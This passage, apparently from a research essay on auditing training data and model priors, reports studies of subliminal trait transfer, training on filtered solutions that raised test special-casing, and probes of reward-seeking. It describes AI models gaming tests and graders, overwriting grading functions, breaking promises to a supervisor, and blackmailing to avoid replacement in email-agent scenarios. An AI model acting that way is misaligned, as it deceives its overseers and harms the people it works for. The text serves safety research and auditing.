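Subliminal learning can occur even when teacher and student don't share a base model, contrary to Cloud and colleagues' summary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small open models that differed in one respect at a time, and found some transfer in every combination they tested.

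| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Same design, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

A control is a student trained on numbers from a model with no induced preference. When the teacher and student had different designs, 774 students beat every control. Chance would rarely produce more than 229, so the effect is real. But it is small, and the last column exaggerates it by counting only the students that beat every control. The small effect may be why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from a teacher based on the open model OLMo to a student based on Qwen.

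Part of the signal was simply the frequency of the numbers. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher used each number first, then filled new lists with numbers drawn independently at those frequencies. These lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. An auditor could detect skewed frequencies by counting, but she couldn't tell that the skew favors dogs over elephants without a model that links the numbers to the animals.

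Tang and colleagues also held the teacher's numbers fixed and varied only how much pretraining the student had received. Students from late in pretraining generally acquired much more of the preference than students from early in pretraining. The early and late students are checkpoints of the same network, so the difference can't come from the network's design or its weights before pretraining.

This work weakens the view that the signal is private to one set of weights. Networks trained on similar text evidently come to associate some of the same numbers with the same animals. The theorem still holds, because it shows that shared weights are enough for transfer, not that they are necessary. The effect also still depends on the learner, since it shrinks steeply as the match between teacher and learner gets worse. For developers, the newer result is less reassuring than the old one, because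 choosing a teacher from another family reduces the risk without removing it. *Subliminal learning across models* reports that favorable attitudes can also pass between model families through ordinary filtered prose, although some researchers would call that "subtle generalization", since the prose keeps faint associations with its subject.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is an artifact of the training settings. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on. In their experiments, the preference appeared with medium-sized add-ons, faded with very small and very large ones, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

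A 2026 reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, attributes the results of those experiments to their training settings. With a suitable step size for each add-on and up to a million examples instead of ten thousand, the preference appeared for every size of add-on and under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues also found it under full fine-tuning, so the word "artifact" in Nief and colleagues' title is too strong.

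Their other main finding, which is more useful to an auditor, is that the transmitted trait can depend on the system prompt. A student trained under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers about favorite animals when tested under the same prompt. With no system prompt the rate was 13 percent, close to the untrained model's 9 percent, and with Qwen's default prompt it was below 1 percent. Inoculation prompting similarly ties traits to a phrase. This dependence makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to transmit anything, but it also means that a test under the wrong prompt can miss the trait completely.

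### Honest solutions that led to more cheating

Number lists are an extreme case, because hardly any developer fine-tunes an assistant on them. In 2025, researchers found a related problem in data that looks much more like ordinary training material. They asked whether a model could learn to cheat from examples whose final answers were all honest.

The task was to write short programs. Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by *special-casing*, which means recognizing that input and returning the wrong answer on purpose. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini in a system prompt to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and 28 percent of its solutions did so.

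They then tried to remove the cheating. For each problem they sampled ten solutions, favored honest ones, and used an AI judge to filter out the remaining cheats it detected. This left 146 examples, few enough for the researchers to check many by hand. They also searched for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed.

Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than before. Another copy, trained on honest solutions with the system prompt included, cheated less. Both copies learned from honest solutions by the same model, so the difference came from removing the prompt.

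The researchers also report that training on their honest examples produced nearly as much cheating as training only on examples of cheating. This comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, because the cheating examples still included the prompt that had asked for cheating. Such a request reduces how much bad behavior a model learns from the examples, as in inoculation prompting.

Critics replied that the solutions were honest but the reasoning written before them was more questionable. In half of the reasoning passages the model mentioned the test cases, in 32 percent it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20 percent it noticed that a test was wrong. In one, it considered adding a condition to get around the faulty tests, then wrote the correct program anyway. On this view, training reinforced the habit of thinking about how to satisfy the tests, so one would expect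 more cheating.

The researchers largely accept this. When they trained other models on the same data, GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already cheated a lot, cheated less. All of them cheated more than they did after training with the original prompt left in. We wouldn't expect a signal that only GPT-4o-mini could read to affect related models so consistently, so some of the effect probably came from the visible reasoning. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help to show how much, and several critics predicted that most of the effect would then disappear.

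If the researchers are right, the experiment is a reason to read whole examples rather than check only the final answers. But reading has limits. When the researchers drew ten examples at random, they judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. Nothing in the file showed that the model had written every solution under encouragement to cheat, which was the most informative fact about the dataset.

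### Reversing the swap

Developers can use the same mechanism to reduce cheating. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains the model on those answers as if they came from a prompt that permits misbehavior. The model learns to behave well even when its instructions allow it to misbehave.

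The method is meant for cases where a flawed reward would sometimes reinforce a bad answer. It prevented models from special-casing code, overwriting the functions that graded them, becoming sycophantic, and writing worse chat answers to satisfy the grading criteria. The developers got these results without improving the reward.

Someone who read only the training files would probably predict the opposite of what happened in both experiments. Training on the first file, which contains neutral requests and honest programs, increased cheating. Training on the second, which contains instructions that permit cheating, reduced it. An auditor needs to know both the prompt that produced each answer and the prompt paired with it in training.

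### What readable data is still good for

A review that stops most bad datasets is still worth having, even if it can't stop all of them. In many of the experiments that produced broad misalignment, the harmful data was visibly harmful. A programmer can spot insecure code, and anyone can object to a recipe for poisonous fish. A reviewer who had never heard of emergent misalignment would have rejected those files. There are exceptions, such as the answers that were harmless individually but together matched Hitler's biography. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues also warn, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, that the danger can be hard to detect from the fine-tuning data alone.

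People can also search data and count what they find. In the hand check of the 146 programs, a simple search for suspicious words found cheats that an AI judge had passed. Searching gives definite answers to some questions, such as whether a test prompt appears word for word in the training set. No comparable search of a model's weights could establish that the model was never trained on the prompt.

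Data is weaker as a basis for prediction, even when people know exactly what it is meant to teach. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, describes a contest based on an experiment with 24 traits. The organizers had trained models to show more or less of each trait and measured how the others changed. They then scored forecasts of these side effects by how well they ranked the changes. The scores ran from 0.19 to 0.36, where uninformed guessing would score about 0 and the best achievable score was 0.85. One of the better entries simply assumed that the traits go together as they do in people. These forecasts contain real information, but nobody should approve a training run on the strength of them. (Forecasts based on a model's internal activity may do better.)

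### Removing examples and replacing them

Data's clearest advantage is that developers can edit it. They can delete part of the training set, retrain, and see what changes. But Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update on fine-tuning with demonstrations, shows that the results of deletion can be misleading.

The team studied three odd behaviors in its Gemini models: refusing to believe that the year was 2026, blackmail in a version of the email-agent scenario, and showing negative emotion when a user kept saying that the model was wrong. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's public fine-tuning data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them with answers from different models. The model showed the first two behaviors when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers. Both largely disappeared when the team used the answers that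 came with the Olmo data, which other companies' models had written. The prompts were identical, so the answers must have caused the difference. Negative emotion depended little on which model wrote the answers, and the team did not investigate its cause.

Next they looked for the examples behind the date confusion and the blackmail. An answer mentioned a date in 734 of the 10,000 examples. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the Olmo ones removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the same examples had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail when they replaced or deleted the 540 examples in which an answer involved role-play. A developer who had tried only deletion would have concluded that these examples were harmless.

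The likely explanation is that when the examples about dates are deleted, the model extends whatever it has learned from Gemini's other answers, which apparently support the same behavior. Replacement adds examples that compete with that behavior. These work like the discriminating examples that separate two rival rules, whereas deletion leaves data that fit both rules.

Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely cause because the teacher and the students had different starting weights. Tang and colleagues' later results weaken that argument, but they found only weak transfer between such models, and the effects here were large. The students were also less confused about the date than the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more inclined to blackmail, so they didn't simply copy it.

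A developer can measure the effect of part of a dataset by retraining, provided she specifies the comparison. The effect of deleting examples and the effect of replacing them are different quantities.

### Showing the data to an outsider

A developer can give an auditor the exact file and publish its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the contents that in practice changes whenever any character does. The auditor, and any later auditor, can then check that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published. The hash doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that file. For that, the auditor needs trustworthy training records or a chance to repeat the run.

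An auditor who can't read a whole file can read a random sample of it. If she reads 300 examples and finds no faults, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the file is faulty. A file of 10,000 could still contain nearly 100 faulty examples.

Google DeepMind's experiment shows that so few examples can matter. When the team started from the Olmo answers and switched to Gemini's on 89 prompts from a safety dataset, blackmail increased. They had picked these prompts because at least one of the two available answers was a refusal. With a sample of 300, the auditor would have a more than 90% chance of seeing at least one of the 89. She would have little reason to object to it, since refusals are expected in a safety dataset.

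### A checklist for data reviews

The table shows what an auditor can establish by reading the file and its records, and what she can learn only by training or testing a model.

| Claim | What the data and its records can settle | What needs a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| The data contains no test prompts or banned material | Exact wording, by search; rewordings less reliably | Whether the model has nevertheless acquired the unwanted behavior |
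| The examples show correct behavior | Whether each answer and its visible reasoning are acceptable | Whether the model learns the behavior for the intended reason |
| The examples cover a kind of case | How many examples fit a written definition | Whether the model treats those cases as one kind |
| Faulty examples are rare | An upper limit on their share, from a random sample | Whether the few that remain make a difference |
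| The data came from a safe source | Which model wrote it, under which prompts, and how anyone selected from it | Whether that model has unwanted traits, and whether they pass to this student |
| A certain part of the data causes a behavior | Which examples belong to that part | What happens after deleting it, and after replacing it |
| This file produced this model | Whether the file matches its published hash | Whether repeating the training gives a similar model |

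The row about sources usually gets too little attention. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it, since filtering the text by content is not enough. The same record should include how the data was selected, because Long and Paulo produced a preference purely by choosing which random numbers to train on.

A small trial run is often feasible for the right-hand column. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used such runs to confirm hidden signals, training a separate add-on on each suspect dataset and testing the result. It found transfer in all eight of its new tasks and reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer without harming task performance.

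The trial has to use the same base model as the real run, at the same stage of training, because a different student may learn nothing from the same file. It also needs a control student trained on similar data from a teacher without the suspected trait. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* recommends testing every student for a whole list of traits, which helps distinguish real transfer from a general shift in the model's answers.

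The tests should use several system prompts, including the one from training, and record the probabilities the model gives to possible answers as well as the answers themselves. In one run in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the student almost never named the cat as its favorite animal during the first thousand training steps, but the probability it gave to "cat" was already climbing steadily.

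## Probing the prior

A trial run shows what one model learns from one file. To predict what the model would learn from a file nobody has written yet, a developer has to measure the prior itself. She can't read it in the weights, but she can probe it by testing how the model tends to extend examples. Some probes take a few prompts, and others take dozens of training runs. They matter for the comparison with explicit data because a prior that nobody can read might still be predictive, editable or checkable by outsiders.

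### Early probes

In 2021, Dasgupta and colleagues used the dax and fep pictures to measure a learner's bias toward one feature over another. They took test items where the two features conflict, like the red square, and subtracted one half from the share of answers that followed the first feature. The result runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means no preference.

One learner was a small network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, with the presence of the word "film" as the competing feature. When the word appeared in every training review of one sentiment and in none of the other, the network classified only 19.7 percent of the test reviews by sentiment and the rest by the word, a bias of −0.3.

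They also found that more varied training data could do harm. When no training review contained "film", the network still correctly classified 84 percent of the test reviews, all of which contained the word. When half the training reviews of one sentiment contained it, the training set covered more kinds of review, but accuracy on reviews of the other sentiment that contained the word fell to 30.1 percent. The rule that worked without the word also fitted these training reviews, so the network did not have to abandon it to fit the data.

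Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked how many discriminating examples a pretrained model needs before it stops using a bad rule. They fine-tuned language models such as BERT and T5 to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one of their 20 datasets, the verb agreed with its subject in every grammatical sentence, but the noun just before the verb was also always singular. A model could therefore learn agreement or just check whether that noun was singular. The discriminating examples are ungrammatical sentences with a singular noun in that position, which the agreement rule classifies correctly and the noun rule does not.

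Separately, the team measured how easily each pretrained model could learn to detect each feature on its own. The easier the right feature was to extract, relative to the wrong one, the fewer tie-breaking sentences the model needed. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. For some pairs of features, the models adopted the right one without any tie-breaking sentences. Researchers could therefore use ease of extraction to estimate, before fine-tuning, how strongly a prior favored one feature over the other. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that ease of extraction *causes* a model to use a feature.

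### Putting the examples in the prompt

The easiest probe requires no training. The developer of the office assistant could paste her five labeled actions into a prompt and ask the model what to do about an email to a journalist. Language models can pick up a rule from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If fine-tuning on the same examples led the model to the same rule, she could predict the result of a training run with a few seconds of prompting.

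Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning in 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The models had to learn an invented grammar from sample strings, so the grammar could not have appeared in their pretraining data. The researchers gave each model the same strings either as fine-tuning data or in its prompt, then checked whether the same new strings were easy or hard for both versions to predict.

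The correlation was positive but below 0.8, which leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. It tended to fall as the number of examples grew, and real fine-tuning sets are large. The two versions performed about equally well on grammars that differed from the one they had learned, and both did well only on the closest grammar.

Models also differed greatly in how well they learned from prompts, but fine-tuning on enough examples brought all of them to a nearly perfect score. A bad answer from a prompted model may therefore only mean that the model learns poorly from prompts. The grammars had no meaning and the models had no assistant training, so the comparison doesn't show how well prompting predicts the spread of a value. Prompting predicted almost nothing in at least one case, where Cloud and colleagues put their teacher's examples in a prompt and could not reliably detect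 the trait that fine-tuning transmitted. A developer can treat a wrong answer as a warning that takes little effort to get, but a right answer is only weak evidence that fine-tuning will go as intended.

### Looking inside the network before fine-tuning

Someone who has a model's weights can record its internal activity and look for features it might build on. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested whether such features predict what a model will do with new examples.

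One experiment used facts a model had already learned, such as which continent a place is on. The researchers assigned each continent a random animal, say a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia, and fine-tuned the model on sentences about an invented novel in which the emblem of Italy shows a crab. No sentence mentioned continents. They then asked the model for the emblems of places that were not in the training set. A model that gives Munich a crab has used something it learned in pretraining to extend the examples.

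The experiment covered 70 relations and 11 open models. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, yet some relations generalized to new subjects and others didn't, so the training score couldn't distinguish them. Before fine-tuning, the researchers had trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes weighted sums of the network's internal activity, to identify the continent when the model processed a place name. The more accurate the probe was for a relation, the better the new relation generalized. Within each model, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92.

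The model's ability to state the original fact was a worse predictor. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for recall, the number of answers and training subjects, and how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text. The probe also helped predict mistakes. When a fine-tuned model wrongly paired Munich with a zebra, for example, the zebra's continent was more often among the probe's top guesses for Munich than among the pretrained model's.

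This is good evidence that people can predict from a prior without being able to inspect it. But the researchers chose the hidden relation, so the probe measured how readily a model would learn that particular rule. A developer usually wants to know which of two plausible rules a model will learn. She could probe for both and compare the results, much as Lovering and colleagues did, but the emblem experiment didn't compare two plausible relations.

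Researchers use a similar method for character traits. To find a *persona vector*, they prompt a model to behave in a certain way, such as maliciously, and then to behave in the opposite way. A judge model keeps only the coherent answers that show the intended behavior. The vector is the difference between the average internal activity in the two sets of answers,

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

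Adding a multiple of *v* to the network's activity while it writes makes the trait stronger, which is called steering.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the vectors of four traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humor) in 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. They found usable vectors after only 0.22 percent of pretraining. Vectors may exist earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model writes coherently. Evil was near full strength after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

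Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the assistant after all of its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The vectors kept changing, though, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A broadly similar pattern appeared in Apertus-8B, an open model with a different mix of training data.

These results fit Marks and colleagues' account, in which fine-tuning selects among characters made available by pretraining. They don't show which character a given set of examples will select. A persona vector for evil shows that a model can express the trait and provides a way to measure it, but probably every model trained on enough human writing can express it.

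### Predicting how far a trait will spread

A developer who knows that her fine-tuning data taught a bad habit in one domain may want to know how far it spread. Emergent misalignment shows that such habits can spread widely. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that the spread often follows a simple formula.

They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights: two from the Qwen family and one each from Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba. The training answers showed either an unsafe persona, which gave dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, or a sycophantic one, which endorsed users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine. The team varied settings such as the learning rate, so some versions picked up the persona strongly and others hardly at all. A judge model then measured how often each version showed the persona in-domain and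 out-of-domain, on subjects such as cooking, home repair and finance. The two rates were related by

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub> are the shares of answers that show the persona in the two domains. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1 and 16 percent about −1. The intercept α and slope β are constant for each pair of domains. The probit of exactly 0 or 100 percent is infinite, so when *k* of *n* answers showed the persona, the team used (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1) as the rate.

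For each of 14 pairs of domains, a single line accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in results across all five models (R² ≥ 0.9). Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder. Lines fitted to four models predicted the fifth with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe behavior, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe behavior, the line predicted the fifth model's results less accurately than that model's own average would have.

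To see how a prediction works, take Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on dangerous medical advice and tested on cybersecurity, where the slope is about 0.77. Suppose (these rates are invented) that an earlier version gave dangerous advice in 50 percent of its medical answers and 20 percent of its cybersecurity answers. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, the intercept is Φ⁻¹(0.2) = −0.84. If a new version gives dangerous advice in 90 percent of its medical answers, then

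$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx -0.84 + 0.77 \times 1.28 \approx 0.15$$

and *p*<sub>out</sub> is about 56 percent. Scaling up in simple proportion would have given 36 percent. With a typical error of 10 points, the developer should expect a rate somewhere around 46 to 66 percent, which is precise enough to tell her not to release the model.

OLMo was the main exception. When the models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, its slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. When the team predicted OLMo's cooking advice after the same training, R² was −6.81, but this is a harsh measure because OLMo's rates in that test hardly varied. The actual error was about 14 points.

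For these traits, five different models mostly extended the examples in much the same way, which complicates the argument that what examples teach depends on the learner. It doesn't refute the argument, because the examples contain no cooking advice, so something else must determine how the models answer questions about cooking. If the similarity holds more widely, researchers could measure some features of a prior once and reuse the result for many models.

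### Changing the slope

Mukherjee and colleagues also changed how far unsafe behavior spread, without changing the training data, by updating only some of the network's layers. With medical training data and home-repair test questions, the slope was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. More familiar ways of restraining training made little difference. In the largest model, changing the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or training a small add-on instead of all the weights moved the slopes by at most 0.13.

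A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread, since the intercept could be higher, so the team compared versions with nearly the same in-domain rate. Across all 1,450 comparisons, updating the last layers reduced the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points. But when both versions were unsafe in at least half of their in-domain answers, the median reduction was 28 points. The choice of layers made no such difference for sycophancy, which spread to new subjects at about the same rate as it appeared in-domain.

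Developers can therefore partly edit a prior. If two developers train on the same file but update different layers, their models can behave the same on the subject the file covers and differently elsewhere. Steering with a persona vector is even quicker, since a developer can measure its effect without training, but the effect lasts only while she applies the vector.

Mukherjee and colleagues' rates also depend heavily on how the answers are judged. Of the same 547,156 answers, 25.4 percent counted as unsafe under their own instructions to the judge, but 4.3 percent did under the stricter scoring from Betley and colleagues' work. The straight-line pattern appeared under both, but a developer who calibrated a line with one judge and applied it with another would get meaningless results.

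### Giving a model conflicting beliefs

In reinforcement learning, one model might write good code because users want it, and another because the grader, the automatic procedure that scores its answers, rewards it. The two models follow different rules, but they behave the same on every training example where the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the rules by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. If *R* is how often a copy uses a certain style, the measure is

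$$R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

A positive result means the model tends to side with the grader. The team mostly used the same difference in log-odds, which is more informative when a rate is near 0 or 100 percent.

The probe works only if the documents describe conflicting preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and the test failed. One model, which the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favored a certain style. It adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must support the law. The documents were training examples too, and their effect depended on what the model already valued.

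To check the improved method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The team attributes this to how it trained that model, which is plausible, but the method's record on known cases is still imperfect.

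They then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, while the outcomes of conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little.

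In a related experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
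|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The same documents moved the late checkpoint by 78 points and the early one by 16. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the later checkpoints absorb documents better or reason for longer, but found that neither adequately explained the trend. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, since grading might influence a model's behavior in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

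### Traits that someone has to name first

Nearly all of these probes can find only what somebody thought to look for. A linear probe for continents can't reveal that a model is sorting cities by the length of their names. None of the persona studies would have led anyone to ask about fishing trips, the phrase that drew misaligned answers from a model trained on poisonous fish recipes. A person reading a training file, however, can notice something she wasn't looking for.

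The probes also differ in what they require of an outsider.

| Probe | Access needed | What to name beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | The model's ordinary interface | The new cases to ask about |
| Ambiguous training sets | Permission to fine-tune | Two competing features |
| Linear probes, persona vectors | The weights | A relation or trait |
| Lines between domains | Permission to fine-tune, and earlier results in both domains | A persona and both domains |
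| Conflicting beliefs | Permission to fine-tune many copies | The parties whose wishes might conflict |

Outsiders can do all of this on open models without seeing the training data, but on closed models they depend on the developer. Højmark's team included researchers from Apollo Research, which is outside OpenAI, but they could test the o3 checkpoints only because OpenAI worked with them. The team could not have seen the trend without intermediate checkpoints, which few auditors can access.

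Each pair of domains needs its own line, and fitting one requires out-of-domain results from at least some models. A developer therefore can't fit a line for situations that are too dangerous to test, and lines between safer situations don't show that the dangerous ones follow the same pattern.

### Reading the pretraining text instead

A defender of explicit data can reply that the prior is explicit too, because it came mostly from text, which anyone with access can read. Olmo 3's pretraining data, for example, is public, so a researcher who suspects that science fiction taught the model how AIs behave can search for the stories and count them.

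The reply is partly right, since people who had read the midtraining documents in the cheese and sea-trading experiments could have guessed the direction of most of the results. But nobody can read a whole pretraining set. One person would need more than sixty years to read even the first 0.22 percent of OLMo's, after which persona vectors appeared. Searching is faster, but it again requires knowing what to search for.

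The more fundamental problem is a regress, because pretraining documents are themselves training examples, and their effect depends on the inductive bias of the network that learns from them. Inferring a prior from the text therefore requires knowing what the network learned from the text, which is the same problem one stage earlier. In Mehri and Schütze's experiment, the linear probe still predicted generalization after they had accounted for how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text and how well the model recalled the facts, so it picked up something that a count of mentions would have missed.

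Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, show exactly how this can happen in a very simple two-layer network. The network's output is a weighted sum of input features, and each feature's weight comes from multiplying numbers in the two layers. Many weightings fit the fine-tuning data. Training settles on the one with the lowest total cost, and using feature *d* costs less when a quantity *k<sub>d</sub>* is larger, where

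$$\sqrt{k_d} = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta_d/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2$$

In this formula, β<sub>d</sub> is the feature's weight after pretraining, and *c* is the overall size of the network's starting weights. λ, between −1 and 1, measures how that size was divided between the layers, and γ is the size to which the second layer is reset for fine-tuning. A feature used heavily in pretraining has a larger *k<sub>d</sub>*, so fine-tuning tends to use it again.

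The strength of this tendency depends on λ. Suppose *c* = 0.1 and γ² = 0.1, and pretraining gave one feature a weight of 1 and ignored another. If λ = 0, the square roots are 2.31 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, so the penalty for a small weight is less than a quarter as large on the first. If λ = −0.99, the square roots are about 0.12 and 0.10, and the preference nearly disappears.

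In this network, λ does not affect what pretraining learns. Two networks pretrained on the same data could therefore give the same answers and still diverge in fine-tuning, like the pair of transformers that Reizinger and colleagues cite. Reading the data would not reveal the difference. The theory distinguishes four regimes as the starting weights vary, according to whether fine-tuning depends on pretraining and whether it concentrates on a few features. Anguita and colleagues found that starting weights also affected generalization in image classifiers and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The theory shows that the gap between text and prior is possible, but language models are much more complicated, so it does not show how large the gap is in practice.

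The regress ends before pretraining, when the weights are random and the remaining bias comes from the architecture and the training algorithm. People can read both as computer code, but nobody can predict from that code whether a model will become sycophantic.

Perhaps the regress hardly matters, because trillions of tokens leave so little open that any reasonable learner would end up with much the same prior. The shared lines are some evidence for this, since Falcon Mamba's results fell close to them even though its architecture differs from that of the other four models. OLMo's exception is evidence against it, as is Tang and colleagues' finding that changing only the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data greatly weakened subliminal learning. Even if most learners do converge, we would still need to find out what prior they share. Mukherjee and colleagues found the slopes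 by fine-tuning and testing models, and there is no known way to calculate them from the pretraining text.

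## Choosing between more examples and a different prior

A developer can accept that her model has a prior and still rely on data, because enough evidence outweighs any prior that doesn't rule out the right answer. Mathematically, this holds only if the rival rules give different answers on the examples she adds.

### How many examples it takes

Suppose the office assistant's prior favors the money rule so heavily that the odds against the wider rule are 1,000 to 1. The developer adds free emails to journalists with the label "ask", and each of these examples is ten times as likely under the wider rule as under the money rule. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the odds by ten. Three examples bring the odds to even, and six make them 1,000 to 1 in favor of the wider rule. If the odds against the intended rule are *O* to 1 and each example favors it by a factor of *L*, the number of examples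 needed to reach even odds is

$$n = \frac{\log O}{\log L}$$

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the prior odds, so even an extreme prior takes few examples to overcome. Six examples bring odds of a million to one against the rule to even, only three more than for odds of 1,000 to 1. Labeling errors can add more examples than an extreme prior does. If 40 percent of labels are wrong, *L* is only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and it takes about 17 examples to bring odds of 1,000 to 1 to even.

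A purchase labeled "ask" is equally likely under both rules, so *L* = 1 and log *L* = 0. The developer can add a million of these, and the odds will still be 1,000 to 1 against the rule she wants. She should count discriminating examples, since the total size of the dataset is a very poor guide to their number.

Networks can respond to discriminating examples in roughly this way, though they aren't ideal Bayesian learners. The model trained on the charter documents did so in Baines and colleagues' sea-trading experiment.

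The developer could sample many real requests and hope to find discriminating examples among them. Suppose the two rules disagree on one request in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one discriminating example, and she would need 600,000 requests to expect six. She could write six herself in an hour, but only if she had already thought of the rival rule.

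### Rivals nobody guessed

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash to have certain positive traits. To teach one of them, "appropriate agency", the team generated examples in which a user's question leaves out something important and the model asks for clarification. Unexpectedly, the trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

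Each example was reasonable on its own, but they all fit the rule "always ask" as well as "ask when the question is unclear". The data had too few clear questions with direct answers to separate the two rules. The team sees this as a general hazard. If nearly every example has the form "in situation X, do Y", a model can reduce its training error by learning to do Y everywhere.

Mixing in the ordinary fine-tuning data helped a lot with problems caused by such narrow data. This makes sense because ordinary chats include many situations that don't call for the trait. They can rule out rival interpretations that nobody has thought of, but only if those interpretations give wrong answers in ordinary chats.

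The team also built a program to look for rival rules that the model might have learned. A language model reads batches of transcripts and lists recurring patterns. The program merges the lists, keeps patterns that turned up more than once, and counts how often each occurs in a larger sample. In one dataset, it found that many answers opened by validating the user's feelings. The team suspected that these examples were teaching the model to endorse delusions, so they removed them and retrained. The share of answers with such openings fell from 26 to 20 percent, but the model endorsed delusions about as often as before. A developer who uses such a program still has to test which of the rules it finds matter.

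### Changing the prior to save on examples

If the prior already favors the intended rule, the developer needs fewer examples, and those examples don't have to rule out every rival rule. The best evidence for this comes from the safety experiments of Li and colleagues, who tested their midtraining method on agents as well as on cheese preferences.

Researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two open models on documents discussing the spec, then fine-tuned them on short conversations in which the assistant follows it. They tested the models on something quite different from these conversations, email-agent scenarios like the blackmail one, in which the model could avoid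 being replaced by leaking secrets or endangering an employee.

Training on both the documents and the conversations reduced the share of misaligned choices from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Neither came close to this alone. Fine-tuning without the documents, on conversations that also included written-out reasoning about the spec, left rates of 48 and 14 percent. The documents therefore helped the older model much more than the newer one, which achieved most of its improvement from demonstrations with reasoning.

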